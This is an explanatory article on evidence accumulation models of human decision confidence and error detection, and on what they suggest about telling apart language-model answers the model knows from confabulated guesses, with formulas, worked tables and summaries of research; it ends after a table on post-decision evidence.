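# Evidence accumulation models and whether a language model knows or guesses

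## Evidence accumulation and how a language model answers

Evidence accumulation models, also called sequential-sampling models, describe mathematically how a person or an animal chooses between options from noisy information. The decision-maker adds up small, unreliable pieces of evidence and answers once the total is large enough. Psychologists adopted the idea from statistics in the 1960s because it explains both which option people choose and how long they take.

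A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, also has to choose one answer from many. Sometimes it answers without having learned the relevant fact, and its guess reads as fluently as an answer it knows. Researchers have therefore begun to study whether an answer builds up inside a language model as a human decision does, and whether the course of that build-up shows that the model is guessing. Most of their experiments use small and mid-sized open-weight models, whose internal states anyone can inspect, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems.

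### The drift diffusion model

The drift diffusion model is the best-known model of this family. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduces it with a task in which people watch a cloud of dots on a screen. A fraction of the dots move left or right together while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to report the common direction. In the monkey brain, some neurons fire more for leftward motion and others for rightward motion, but both signals fluctuate so much that the wrong one may be stronger at any instant. Adding up the difference between them over time cancels much of the fluctuation.

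The model reduces this sum to one number, x, the decision variable. Its sign shows which option the evidence favours so far, and its size shows by how much. It starts at 0 and changes according to

dx = v dt + s dW

In a short time dt, x changes by a steady amount v dt plus a random amount s dW, which has mean zero and variance s² dt. The drift rate v represents the quality of the evidence, which is high when nearly all the dots move together and zero when none do. When x reaches one of two bounds, +a or −a, the decision-maker stops and gives the corresponding answer. If v is positive, +a is the correct answer and −a is the error. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, also describe a starting point away from zero, for someone who leans towards one answer beforehand, and a non-decision time for seeing the stimulus and making the movement.

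The model comes from a statistical test that Abraham Wald and George Barnard developed independently during the Second World War. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and someone wants to find out which in as few tosses as possible. A head is 1.5 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so it adds log 1.5, about 0.41, to a running total. A tail subtracts the same amount. A person who starts with even odds and wants 95% certainty needs odds of 19 to 1, which corresponds to a total of 2.94 in either direction. They can stop as soon as heads or tails lead by eight.

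Howard, Luzardo and Tiganj (2018), in *Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, translate this procedure into psychologists' terms. The log of the prior odds becomes the starting point, the average contribution of one observation becomes the drift rate, and the log odds at which the observer stops become the bound. As the observations get smaller and more frequent, the running total becomes the continuous process above. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, and Bogacz and colleagues extend this result to the drift diffusion model. The proof assumes that the observations are independent of one another, which is true of coin tosses but not of the layers of a language model.

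For the basic model, the share of correct answers and the mean decision time have short formulas:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

The second has no value at v = 0, where Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the limit a²/s². With the noise s set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas yield:

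| Drift rate v | Bound a | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |

At a drift of 1, doubling the bound raises accuracy by ten percentage points but makes the average decision take about two and a half times as long. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. At zero drift, doubling the bound makes the average decision take four times as long, and accuracy stays at 50%.

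The zero-drift rows describe a pure guess. Noise alone moves x until it reaches a bound, as it always eventually does, and the decision-maker then gives an answer as definite as any other. Because x ends at +a or −a, just as it does after an easy question, the final amount of evidence cannot separate a guess from a well-founded choice. The time taken separates them only weakly, because the two distributions overlap heavily. With a = 1, guesses take 1.0 units on average and decisions with a drift of 1 take 0.76, while the formulas of Srivastava and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.58.

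In the basic model, correct and wrong answers to equally difficult questions have the same distribution of decision times, so decision time cannot be used to tell them apart. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff changed this in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Most errors then come from trials with a low drift rate, which also take longer, so wrong answers are slower on average. Wrong answers are often slower in real data too, which gives people some reason to trust a slow decision less.

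In a race model, each option has its own accumulator instead of sharing a single running total, and the first accumulator to reach its threshold determines the choice (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*). In the linear ballistic accumulator, every total rises in a straight line, and only its starting level and speed differ from trial to trial. In the racing diffusion model, the totals also fluctuate as they rise. Race models can handle any number of options, so they suit a language model better than a model limited to two. However, Bogacz and colleagues show that a race between independent accumulators does not reduce to the drift diffusion model and so lacks its optimality.

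It is less clear how well these models describe behaviour outside the laboratory. Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications on decisions in traffic, such as when to brake or cross a road. Several comparisons favoured evidence accumulation over a fixed delay or a threshold on momentary evidence. However, accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds of model, and in most of the publications the model was tested only on the data used to fit it. Fitting an accumulation model to a language model raises the same problem, because a good fit shows that accumulation could have produced the data but does not rule out other processes.

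### Deciding when time runs out

A bound presupposes that the decision-maker may choose when to stop. In many experiments a signal at a fixed time T demands an answer at once, and the person has to go with whichever side x is on. By then x follows a normal distribution with mean vT and standard deviation s√T, so the chance of a correct answer is

accuracy = Φ(v√T/s)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With v = s = 1 and T = 0.76, this fixed-time decision is correct 81% of the time. The decision with a bound was correct in 88% of cases for the same average time, and a fixed-time decision needs about 1.39 units to match it. The bound saves time on runs where the evidence is clear early and leaves more for the others.

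The final value of x is also more informative in a fixed-time decision, because its size varies instead of always being the same, as it is after a decision with a bound, and a guess tends to end nearer to zero. This is only a loose tendency, since at T = 1 a pure guess ends more than one unit from zero in about a third of runs, and one unit is the average endpoint for a drift of 1.

An ordinary language model works to a fixed time of this kind. It produces text in small units, and for each unit it runs once through a stack of processing layers, a computation known as a forward pass. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) points out that a common word in a predictable context gets as many layers as a rare word in a new construction. Two designs discussed there, the Universal Transformer and Mixture-of-Depths, instead let the amount of processing differ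 between words, and early-exit methods stop before the last layer once an intermediate prediction looks good enough. The standard design has no bound, so the model answers with whatever state it has reached after the last layer. This stopping rule doesn't determine whether anything accumulates across the layers.

### From a question to an answer

When someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, the program first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the model's layers then modify these vectors in turn. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open-weight model used repeatedly in research on confidence, has a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens and 28 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

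A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, so the last position can take up both "capital" and "Australia". A small neural network then processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) follows other interpretability research in treating this running vector as a residual stream that the layers read from and write to. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses the final state as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the attention blocks and small networks.

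To turn that final state into a prediction, the model multiplies it by an output matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. If "Canberra" has a logit of 14, "Sydney" 12 and "Melbourne" 10, and everything else is negligible, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable token, here "Canberra". Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and would write "Sydney" about one time in nine. The chosen token is added to the text, and the procedure repeats for the next one.

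Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them changes no probability. If the choice is only between "Canberra" and "Sydney", the logit difference of 2 gives the token with the higher logit a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. This matches the first row of the table above because both formulas turn log odds into a probability. In the drift diffusion model, 2va/s² is the log odds that the choice is correct, whereas the logit difference is the log odds that the language model will write one token rather than the other. A language model can be very likely to write something false. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far the final logit difference still behaves like a decision variable.

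The sum over layers resembles the running total x in that each step adds something to what came before. But each layer works on what earlier layers have produced, rather than on a new observation of the world. There is also no equivalent of the noise term within a pass, because the same model given the same text produces, for practical purposes, the same logits every time. Chance enters when the model samples a token. "Noise" across layers must therefore mean something else, such as differences between questions or between wordings of one question.

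Three things in a language model could stand in for time. The first is the layers, which come in a fixed order. A technique called the logit lens shows which token the model would predict at each layer.

Reasoning tokens are another clock. Many current models write out working text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) describes such chains of thought as a way to move repeated computation out of the network and into the stream of tokens. A trace of a thousand tokens takes a 28-layer model through 28,000 layer steps, and each token can build on all the earlier ones. Unlike the number of layers, the length of a trace varies from question to question and depends on the model's own output, so it at least allows for something like a bound.

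Third, a user can ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. The samples are independent, as Wald's test requires, and the user can stop once one answer is far enough ahead. A few samples give only a coarse estimate. After four, the share of the most common answer can only be a quarter, a half, three quarters or all. More samples make the estimate more precise, but they only measure the model's own output distribution. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 70%, a hundred samples will almost certainly show that Sydney is its most likely answer, but they will add no evidence about whether Sydney is the capital.

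### Knowledge, luck, confabulation and false belief

An answer may be true or false, and the model may or may not have learned something that supports it, which gives four cases. A known answer is true and has support, as when the model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A lucky guess is true without support. A confabulation is a specific, fluent and false answer that a model gives without knowledge to support it. A firmly stored false belief is a mistake the model has learned, perhaps from many texts that repeat it.

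Accuracy alone does not distinguish a lucky guess from an answer the model knew. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports experiments that separate the two. Two language models that could look up evidence received prompts with one value missing. Each prompt had two hidden continuations that the models could not tell apart, and the same answer was right under one and wrong under the other. In 64 cases that called for evidence, the models gave 21 answers without it, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by accident. A checking rule that considered only whether the visible information supported the answer caught all 21. Once the missing evidence was available, the ten wrong answers changed to correct ones and the eleven lucky ones stayed the same.

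Papers use the word "confabulation" differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, an influential 2024 article, reserves it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The article distinguishes these errors from consistent ones learned from misconceptions in the training data. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise ties confabulation to missing knowledge and to answers that contradict each other between samples. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), however, a confabulation is a question that the model gets wrong on every rewording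 without expressing uncertainty. That definition includes stable false beliefs and excludes the unstable errors that the other two papers describe, so findings under one usage do not carry over to the other.

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both scattered and repeated errors in 16 sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 5,000 trivia questions. For 1,149 questions, all 16 answers were wrong. In 840 of these, the most common wrong answer appeared at most three times, as one would expect from guessing. In a minority, the model kept giving the same false answer. The researchers had also trained the model to produce a score for whether it could answer a question. The average score rose from 0.41 on the scattered questions to 0.57 on those where the most common wrong answer made up 40% to 60% of the samples. The model was wrong every time in both groups, so the score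 varied with how much the answers agreed as well as with whether they were correct. These figures come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one would presumably fail on fewer of the questions.

The line between having and lacking support is less sharp than the four cases suggest. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions that the model repeatedly answered correctly when asked directly. Other prompts with the same meaning could still produce a false answer. To check that the model had the knowledge, they altered its internal states in a direction meant to favour correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, and less than 8% where it had shown no such knowledge. Errors made despite knowledge and with high certainty occurred at rates of 9% to 43%. Such an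 error is perhaps closest to a decision in which good evidence existed but was not added to the total, and is neither a guess nor a false belief.

The wording of an answer rarely shows whether the model knows or guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Some of the questions lacked a necessary detail, much as "Who won the election?" lacks a country. A model that answers such a question has to supply the detail itself, but only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Like the zero-drift decision, these guesses were stated as definite answers.

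### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers who want a better signal than wording attach a number to each answer, its confidence, and read it as an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. They judge such numbers in two ways. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed share of correct answers: of all answers with a confidence of 70%, about 70% should be right. To measure it, *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the answers into ten bins of equal width by confidence and computes the expected calibration error,

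ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

where zero is perfect. The other measure, AUROC, concerns ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For a detector of errors the roles are reversed, and the wrong answers should score higher.

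If a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and reports 60% confidence in each, all ten fall into one bin where accuracy and confidence are both 60%, so the calibration error is zero. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence scores are useless for finding the four errors. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this case, in which a model reports its average accuracy for every question. Conversely, if the six right answers get 55% and the four wrong ones 45%, the right answer scores higher in all 24 comparisons and the AUROC is 1, but the calibration error is 0.45. Choosing which answers to check requires a high AUROC, and weighing the chance of an error against its consequences requires calibration as well. In the experiments of *Wrong with Confidence*, hedging ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.56.

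Both measures compare confidence with correctness, which is not the same as knowledge. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the other 40, it should get about 20 of the guesses right. A detector that recognised every guess would then reach an AUROC of only 0.875, because the 20 lucky guesses count as correct answers with low scores. False beliefs also lower the AUROC, because models tend to repeat popular misconceptions with confidence, so repeated samples agree on a wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured how much the meaning of an answer varied over five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of 0.58. A weak result on such questions is little evidence of how well the same measure would detect confabulations, where the samples differ in meaning.

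## How human confidence depends on evidence and time

People's confidence in a decision rises with the strength of the stimulus, is higher for correct answers than for errors on equally hard trials, and falls as the decision takes longer. Confidence can't simply measure x in the drift diffusion model, because x always ends at one of its two bounds, which would make people equally sure of every decision. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) collect these findings in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* and ask whether the model can explain them. The differences in confidence could come from the time a decision took, or from evidence that x leaves out.

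### Elapsed time as a sign of difficulty

Decision time helps predict accuracy when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all questions have a drift of 1 towards the correct answer and the other half have zero drift, so that answers to them are pure guesses. The bounds are at +1 and −1, and the noise is s = 1. Among decisions made at time t, those with drift are cosh(1) × exp(−t/2) times as common as guesses. This ratio falls from 1.20 at t = 0.5 to 0.34 at t = 3, so the chance that a decision was a guess rises from 45% to 74%. Expected accuracy falls from 71% to 60%, even though the accumulated evidence is 1 in both cases. If every question had a drift of 1, answers would be right 88% of the time regardless of when they were made.

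Usually difficulty varies over a continuous range. Let the drift v differ between questions according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², so that either answer is equally likely to be right beforehand. For a given v, the evidence x at time t is normal with mean vt and variance t. Bayes' rule combines the two into a normal distribution for v with

mean = x / (t + 1/σ²)

variance = 1 / (t + 1/σ²)

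If x is positive, the answer is correct when v is positive too. The probability of that depends on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero, which gives

P(correct) = Φ(x / √(t + 1/σ²))

With σ = 1 and x = 1, the probability is 79% at t = 0.5 and 69% at t = 3. Psychologists call such an estimate a Bayesian readout. For a given x and t, the estimate is the same whether the decision-maker stopped at a bound or ran out of time because, as Calder-Travis and colleagues point out, the path that x took adds no further information.

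A slower decision can be more confident if it comes from a higher bound. At a drift of 1, doubling the bound from 1 to 2 raises the readout at the mean decision time from 77% to 88%. People told to favour accuracy over speed are also slower and more confident. Among decisions made under the same instructions, slower ones tend to be less confident.

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, tested the idea on two monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds and, after a delay, reported the direction with an eye movement. They got a drink if they were right and nothing if they were wrong. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, and choosing it guaranteed a reward about 80% as large. The monkeys couldn't know while watching the dots whether this sure bet would appear, so they had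 to decide on a direction every time.

The monkeys took the sure bet more often after weak or brief motion. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on trials without the offer, at almost every motion strength and duration. This was also true when the dots moved in exactly the same way each time, so the monkeys must have used more than the visible difficulty of the display. The extra information may have come from the lateral intraparietal area, where firing builds up during such decisions. In recordings from 70 neurons there, the monkeys were more likely to take the sure bet when firing rates were midway between those typical of the two directions, even before the third target appeared.

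Kiani and Shadlen reproduced the behaviour with a model that converted accumulated evidence (x) and elapsed time (t) into the log odds of being correct, and predicted a sure bet when these were low. They fitted its three parameters to the frequency of sure bets and to accuracy on trials where the sure bet wasn't offered. The model then predicted accuracy on trials where the sure bet was declined, with an R² of 0.95. However, longer viewing also changes the amount of evidence, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time.

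In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014), six participants judged which way dots were moving and reported both direction and confidence by looking at a point along one of two bars. Participants were less confident when they took longer to decide at a given motion strength, and more confident when the motion was stronger at a given response time. In a second experiment, five participants sometimes saw the dots' last 160 milliseconds of movement played backwards, which was meant to undo the evidence just gathered. This slowed decisions by an average of 223 milliseconds without detectably changing accuracy, and confidence fell by about as much as the extra time would predict. The reversal could undo the evidence only approximately because it could not cancel noise inside the brain, but this experiment is the most direct evidence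 here that time itself lowers confidence.

### The balance of evidence

In the 1970s, the psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed that confidence depends instead on the balance of evidence, which is the gap between the winning and losing accumulators in a race model when the choice is made. The winner is always at its threshold at that moment, but the loser can be anywhere below. If the threshold is 10, a choice made with the loser at 3 has a balance of 7 and should feel much more certain than one made with the loser at 9.

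Kiani and colleagues combined this idea with elapsed time. Their model has two accumulators whose inputs are strongly but imperfectly opposed, with a correlation of −0.79 in their example. If the correlation were −1, the losing accumulator would mirror the winning one, and confidence could depend only on time. But participants' confidence also varied with motion strength when response time was held fixed, so the model uses both time and the state of the losing accumulator to explain confidence.

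Calder-Travis and colleagues object that race models give up the optimality of the drift diffusion model to explain confidence. They prefer to keep a single total of the evidence and let confidence depend on time and on evidence that arrives after the choice.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded populations of the same kind of neuron while monkeys answered whenever they were ready. Shortly before the response, the activity of neurons representing one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was correct. If decisions ended strictly when a single total reached a threshold, this activity would not differ between correct and incorrect choices, so the threshold in the brain may constrain the evidence less tightly than the basic model assumes.

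### A test of the Bayesian readout

Calder-Travis and colleagues tested whether a single accumulator could produce both decisions and confidence. They asked 48 people to judge which of two arrays contained more dots on average. The number of dots in each array changed every 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 220, but the difference between the two underlying averages was always 90. Every trial was equally hard on average, so differences in average difficulty could not explain a link between time and confidence.

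In half of the blocks, participants answered when they were ready. In the others, the dots disappeared at an unpredictable moment, and participants then had one second to answer. These moments were chosen so that viewing times roughly matched those in the free-response blocks. After each choice, participants rated their confidence on a scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely correct", without time pressure. They learned their score only at the end of each block of 40 trials.

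The researchers preregistered four predictions, two of them about time. They expected confidence to fall with response time when people decided for themselves when to stop, and to fall more steeply than when the experimenter stopped them. Both predictions held, as people were less confident in slower answers when they chose when to respond, but their confidence barely changed with viewing time when the experimenter set how long the dots stayed on screen.

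The other two predictions follow from the bound. If people stop at a bound, the bound fixes the total at the moment of choice, so earlier dots should hardly affect confidence after accounting for response time. Dots from roughly the last 300 milliseconds are still passing through the senses and the motor system when the person commits, so they should matter more. When time runs out first, no bound fixes the total, and the earlier dots should affect confidence too. The ratings agreed with both predictions.

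These results support a shared accumulator without showing how people convert its state into confidence. The team therefore fitted ten versions of the drift diffusion model to more than 30,000 individual ratings. The versions differed in whether the bounds fell over time, whether the drift varied between trials, and whether confidence reflected the evidence alone or a Bayesian readout. In the readout, the evidence X for the chosen answer is divided by a function of time:

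X / (1 − γ + γt)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the time penalty. At γ = 0, time has no effect. At γ = 0.5, the same evidence counts half as much after three units of time as after one.

This divisor is linear in time, whereas the formula derived above contains a square root, because they are based on different assumptions about difficulty. Suppose the observer knows that the drift is scattered around either +μ or −μ with variance σ². Then the log odds of being correct are 2μx/(1 + σ²t), which gives the same ranking of decisions as the readout with γ = σ²/(1 + σ²).

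The four versions that fitted best all let γ differ from its correct value, as if participants had a mistaken idea of how much difficulty varied. The version that described most people had constant bounds and a constant drift, which makes the correct penalty zero, but participants applied one anyway. When the dots disappeared on their own, longer viewing made answers more accurate, but confidence stayed flat because the penalty cancelled the gain in evidence. Calder-Travis and colleagues suggest that, without feedback after each trial, people mistook the flicker in the number of dots for differences between trials.

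It is less certain how excessive the penalty was. Slow free responses were less accurate, and the winning model did not reproduce this decline when simulated with the settings that best explained confidence. Drift may therefore have varied somewhat, which would partly justify a penalty. But the versions that allowed for this variation and used the correct penalty still fitted worse.

The model also predicts average confidence much better than single judgments. Ratings were sorted into four equally common levels, so a random guess would have a 25% chance of matching the level a person chose. The winning model's reported fit corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 26% for the chosen level. Evidence and time explain clear trends in confidence across hundreds of trials, but they leave unexplained most of what makes someone more or less sure on a particular trial.

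### Confidence in wrong answers

Theories of confidence can be compared on errors as well. The simplest one has no time in it. A person receives one noisy impression

d = stimulus + noise

and answers "right" if d is positive and "left" if it is negative. Confidence grows with the size of d. Let the stimulus m be zero or positive, so that "right" is the correct answer (at m = 0, neither answer has support), and let the noise be normal with standard deviation 1. With φ as the normal density, the average size of d is

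m + φ(m)/Φ(m) on correct trials

φ(m)/(1 − Φ(m)) − m on errors

| Stimulus m | Correct answers | Mean size of d when correct | Mean size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An error happens only when the noise outweighs the stimulus. When the stimulus is strong, this is rare, and the noise exceeds the stimulus only slightly, so d ends up just on the wrong side of zero. As the stimulus gets stronger, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors from a common starting point, forming the folded-X pattern.

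In the row for a stimulus of zero, every answer is a guess. If stimuli of all strengths are equally common over a wide range, the probability of being correct given an impression d is Φ(|d|). For a zero stimulus this probability averages 75%, although only half of the answers can be right. An observer whose confidence equals this probability is still perfectly calibrated across all trials, because most impressions of a given size come from real stimuli. Such an observer can feel fairly sure of a pure guess, because noise sometimes produces the same impression as a real stimulus.

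In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues found that when rats sorted mixtures of two odours, the firing of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex changed with difficulty in opposite directions on correct and wrong choices. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, compared human confidence ratings with the same statistical model in perceptual and knowledge-based tasks, and found that confidence in errors fell as the task became easier. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025), average confidence rose from 3.39 on difficult trials to 3.66 on easy ones when people were right, and fell from 2.74 to 2.68 when they were wrong. Small experiments can easily miss this fall because it is less than a quarter of the size of the rise and errors on easy trials are rare.

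Kiani and colleagues found the opposite. Five of their six participants were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. The timing of the confidence reports probably explains the difference. If there is a bound and no later evidence, x is the same on every error, and stronger motion makes errors faster, so the time penalty is smaller. At a bound of 1 and σ = 1, the readout at the mean decision time rises from 76% at a drift of 0.5 to 79% at a drift of 2, for both errors and correct answers. When people rate their confidence after the choice, further evidence has usually begun to count against an error, especially if the stimulus was strong. In *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* (2019), 28 people also judged moving dots but rated their confidence at least a second after the choice, and their ratings showed the signatures of the statistical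 model.

The pattern can also disappear for reasons unrelated to timing. William Adler and Wei Ji Ma showed in 2018 that it depends on which stimuli the experimenter uses, a result that *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (2019) summarises and extends. If the stimulus is only probabilistically related to the right answer, confidence in errors need not fall. Someone guessing a stranger's sex from height alone would say "man" with more confidence at 190 centimetres than at 175, and would be just as confident when the 190-centimetre stranger was a woman. The 75% average for neutral stimuli also requires a range of stimuli that is wide compared with the noise. The 2019 article adds that if people can tell how clear the stimulus is, apart from which answer it favours, ideal confidence can rise with clarity on errors too.

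Finding the folded X also doesn't show that a person computes a probability. The confidence values in the table above follow the same pattern, and they depend only on the size of d. The 2025 study compared seven ways of deriving confidence from the output of artificial neural networks, including the softmax probability and the entropy, and all seven gave lower confidence on easy errors than on difficult ones. The pattern is therefore a weak way to tell theories apart, which matters for a later section that looks for it in language models.

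### Probability or strength of evidence

If the folded X can't settle what confidence measures, an experiment has to vary how reliable the evidence is. Suppose two impressions both have d = 1, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. With a wide range of stimuli, the probability of being correct is 84% in the first case and 69% in the second. A person who reports that probability should be more confident in the first case, while a person who reports only the strength of the evidence should be equally confident in both. In *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022) distinguish these two positions from a third, in which people rely on visible cues to uncertainty as a rule of thumb. They note that researchers have rarely tested the three against one another.

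Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, compared two possible bases for confidence, the size of the sensory signal and the probability of being correct. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, interpret those results as evidence that people use rules of thumb, but object that the theories may make similar predictions for the stimuli used. Their own experiments varied reliability from trial to trial and also found signs that people use rules of thumb. They also argue that the experiment by Sanders and colleagues could not determine whether confidence is Bayesian.

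Other findings favour the view that confidence reflects probability. In *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* (2021), people's confidence rose with the log odds that a Bayesian model assigned to their answer, though the wider literature is equivocal, according to the article. A middle position is that people calculate a probability from wrong assumptions. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (2021) applies this idea to monkeys' choices of a sure bet, and Calder-Travis and colleagues interpret the mistaken time penalty in the same way.

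This position is hard to refute, because it can explain many departures from the ideal as the result of wrong assumptions. Calder-Travis and colleagues concede that a rule of thumb such as "trust slow decisions less" could produce similar ratings, and they did not compare their readout with a range of such rules. In the experiment by Kiani and colleagues, reversed motion lowered confidence without a detectable loss of accuracy. This result counts against raw evidence strength as a complete explanation of confidence, but a learned association between slowness and error explains it as well as a calculated probability does.

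### From perception to memory and knowledge

Most of this evidence comes from decisions about dots that take a few seconds at most. Kiani and colleagues leave open whether elapsed time plays the same part in longer and more complex decisions. Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) raise the same doubt about everyday choices in *How Sure is the Driver?*. In their simulator study, 17 drivers rated their confidence after deciding whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car.

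Memory is a more natural extension, since accumulation models already explain choices and response times in memory tasks. Memory researchers often collect the answer and the confidence rating in a single response, so little or no later evidence can affect the rating. Even then, a Bayesian readout predicts higher confidence in faster answers, and experiments have observed this. Calder-Travis and colleagues consider it an open question whether the readout can explain the other patterns in such data.

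In general knowledge questions, the drift can point towards a wrong answer because what someone remembers may be false, whereas in a perceptual experiment like the dots task it points on average towards the correct answer and errors come from noise. A person who has often heard Sydney mentioned as Australia's leading city, and never learned about Canberra, may have a drift of 1 towards Sydney when asked for the capital. With a bound of 1, this person will usually answer "Sydney", and the readout at the mean decision time is 77%, the same as for someone with an equally strong memory of the right answer. The readout estimates the probability that the choice agrees with the direction of the drift. It equals the probability of being correct only if that direction is reliable, and a person can't discover that it is unreliable by taking more time or drawing more evidence from the same memory.

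Results from quiz questions fit this account only in part. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026), people answered 60 questions with two options, four options or a free response. The study measured how easy each question was by the share of people who got it right, corrected for chance. Confidence in correct answers generally rose as questions became easier, and confidence in wrong answers was lower. On the easiest quarter of the questions, however, confidence in wrong answers went up. This could be because the few people who miss an easy question have learned something false, or because a general sense that the question is easy raises confidence whatever the answer.

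## How people detect their own errors

In the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt showed that people often notice their own mistakes in a fast choice task. His participants could correct most of their errors without being told they had made them. *Errors and Action Monitoring* recounts that these corrections were faster on average than ordinary correct responses, even on the easiest trials, where the same stimulus and response came up twice in a row. People were evidently not starting the task again, so they must already have been processing the information they used for the correction when they pressed the wrong key.

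If people's confidence depended only on the evidence they used to choose, they could never conclude that they had made an error. Someone who answers "right" because the impression d is positive must regard "right" as at least as likely as "left", so their confidence cannot fall below 50%. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call a model with this assumption a first-order model. The Bayesian readout also cannot fall below 50% if people take it at the moment of choice, because the evidence then always favours the chosen answer.

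People sometimes rate their own choices as more likely wrong than right. In the moving-dots experiment of *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, participants rated each choice on a scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct". The choices they rated "certainly wrong" were correct only 23% of the time, and those they rated "certainly correct" 94% of the time. Response times were much less informative about accuracy, which ranged only from about 60% for the slowest choices to 90% for the fastest.

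### Evidence that arrives after the choice

Rabbitt compared a decision to a committee that announces its result before all the votes are in. If the early votes were unrepresentative, the mistake becomes obvious once the rest are counted. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, trace most later theories of error detection to this idea. In 2010, Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer built it into the drift diffusion model. In their version, the person answers when the decision variable x reaches a bound, but x keeps moving for a further time s, and confidence depends on its final value.

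Let y be the evidence for the chosen answer at that later time, with the bound at a, the drift at v and the noise set to 1. Then y has variance s, and its mean is

a + vs after a correct choice

a − vs after an error

The signs differ because an error happens when noise carries x to the wrong bound against the drift. The noise that follows is as likely to go one way as the other, while the drift still points to the correct answer. Later evidence on average confirms correct choices and contradicts wrong ones. With v = 1 and a = 1, this gives:

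| Time after the choice | Mean y when correct | Mean y when wrong | Correct choices with y below 0 | Errors with y below 0 | AUROC of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.6% | 7% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 50% | 0.92 |
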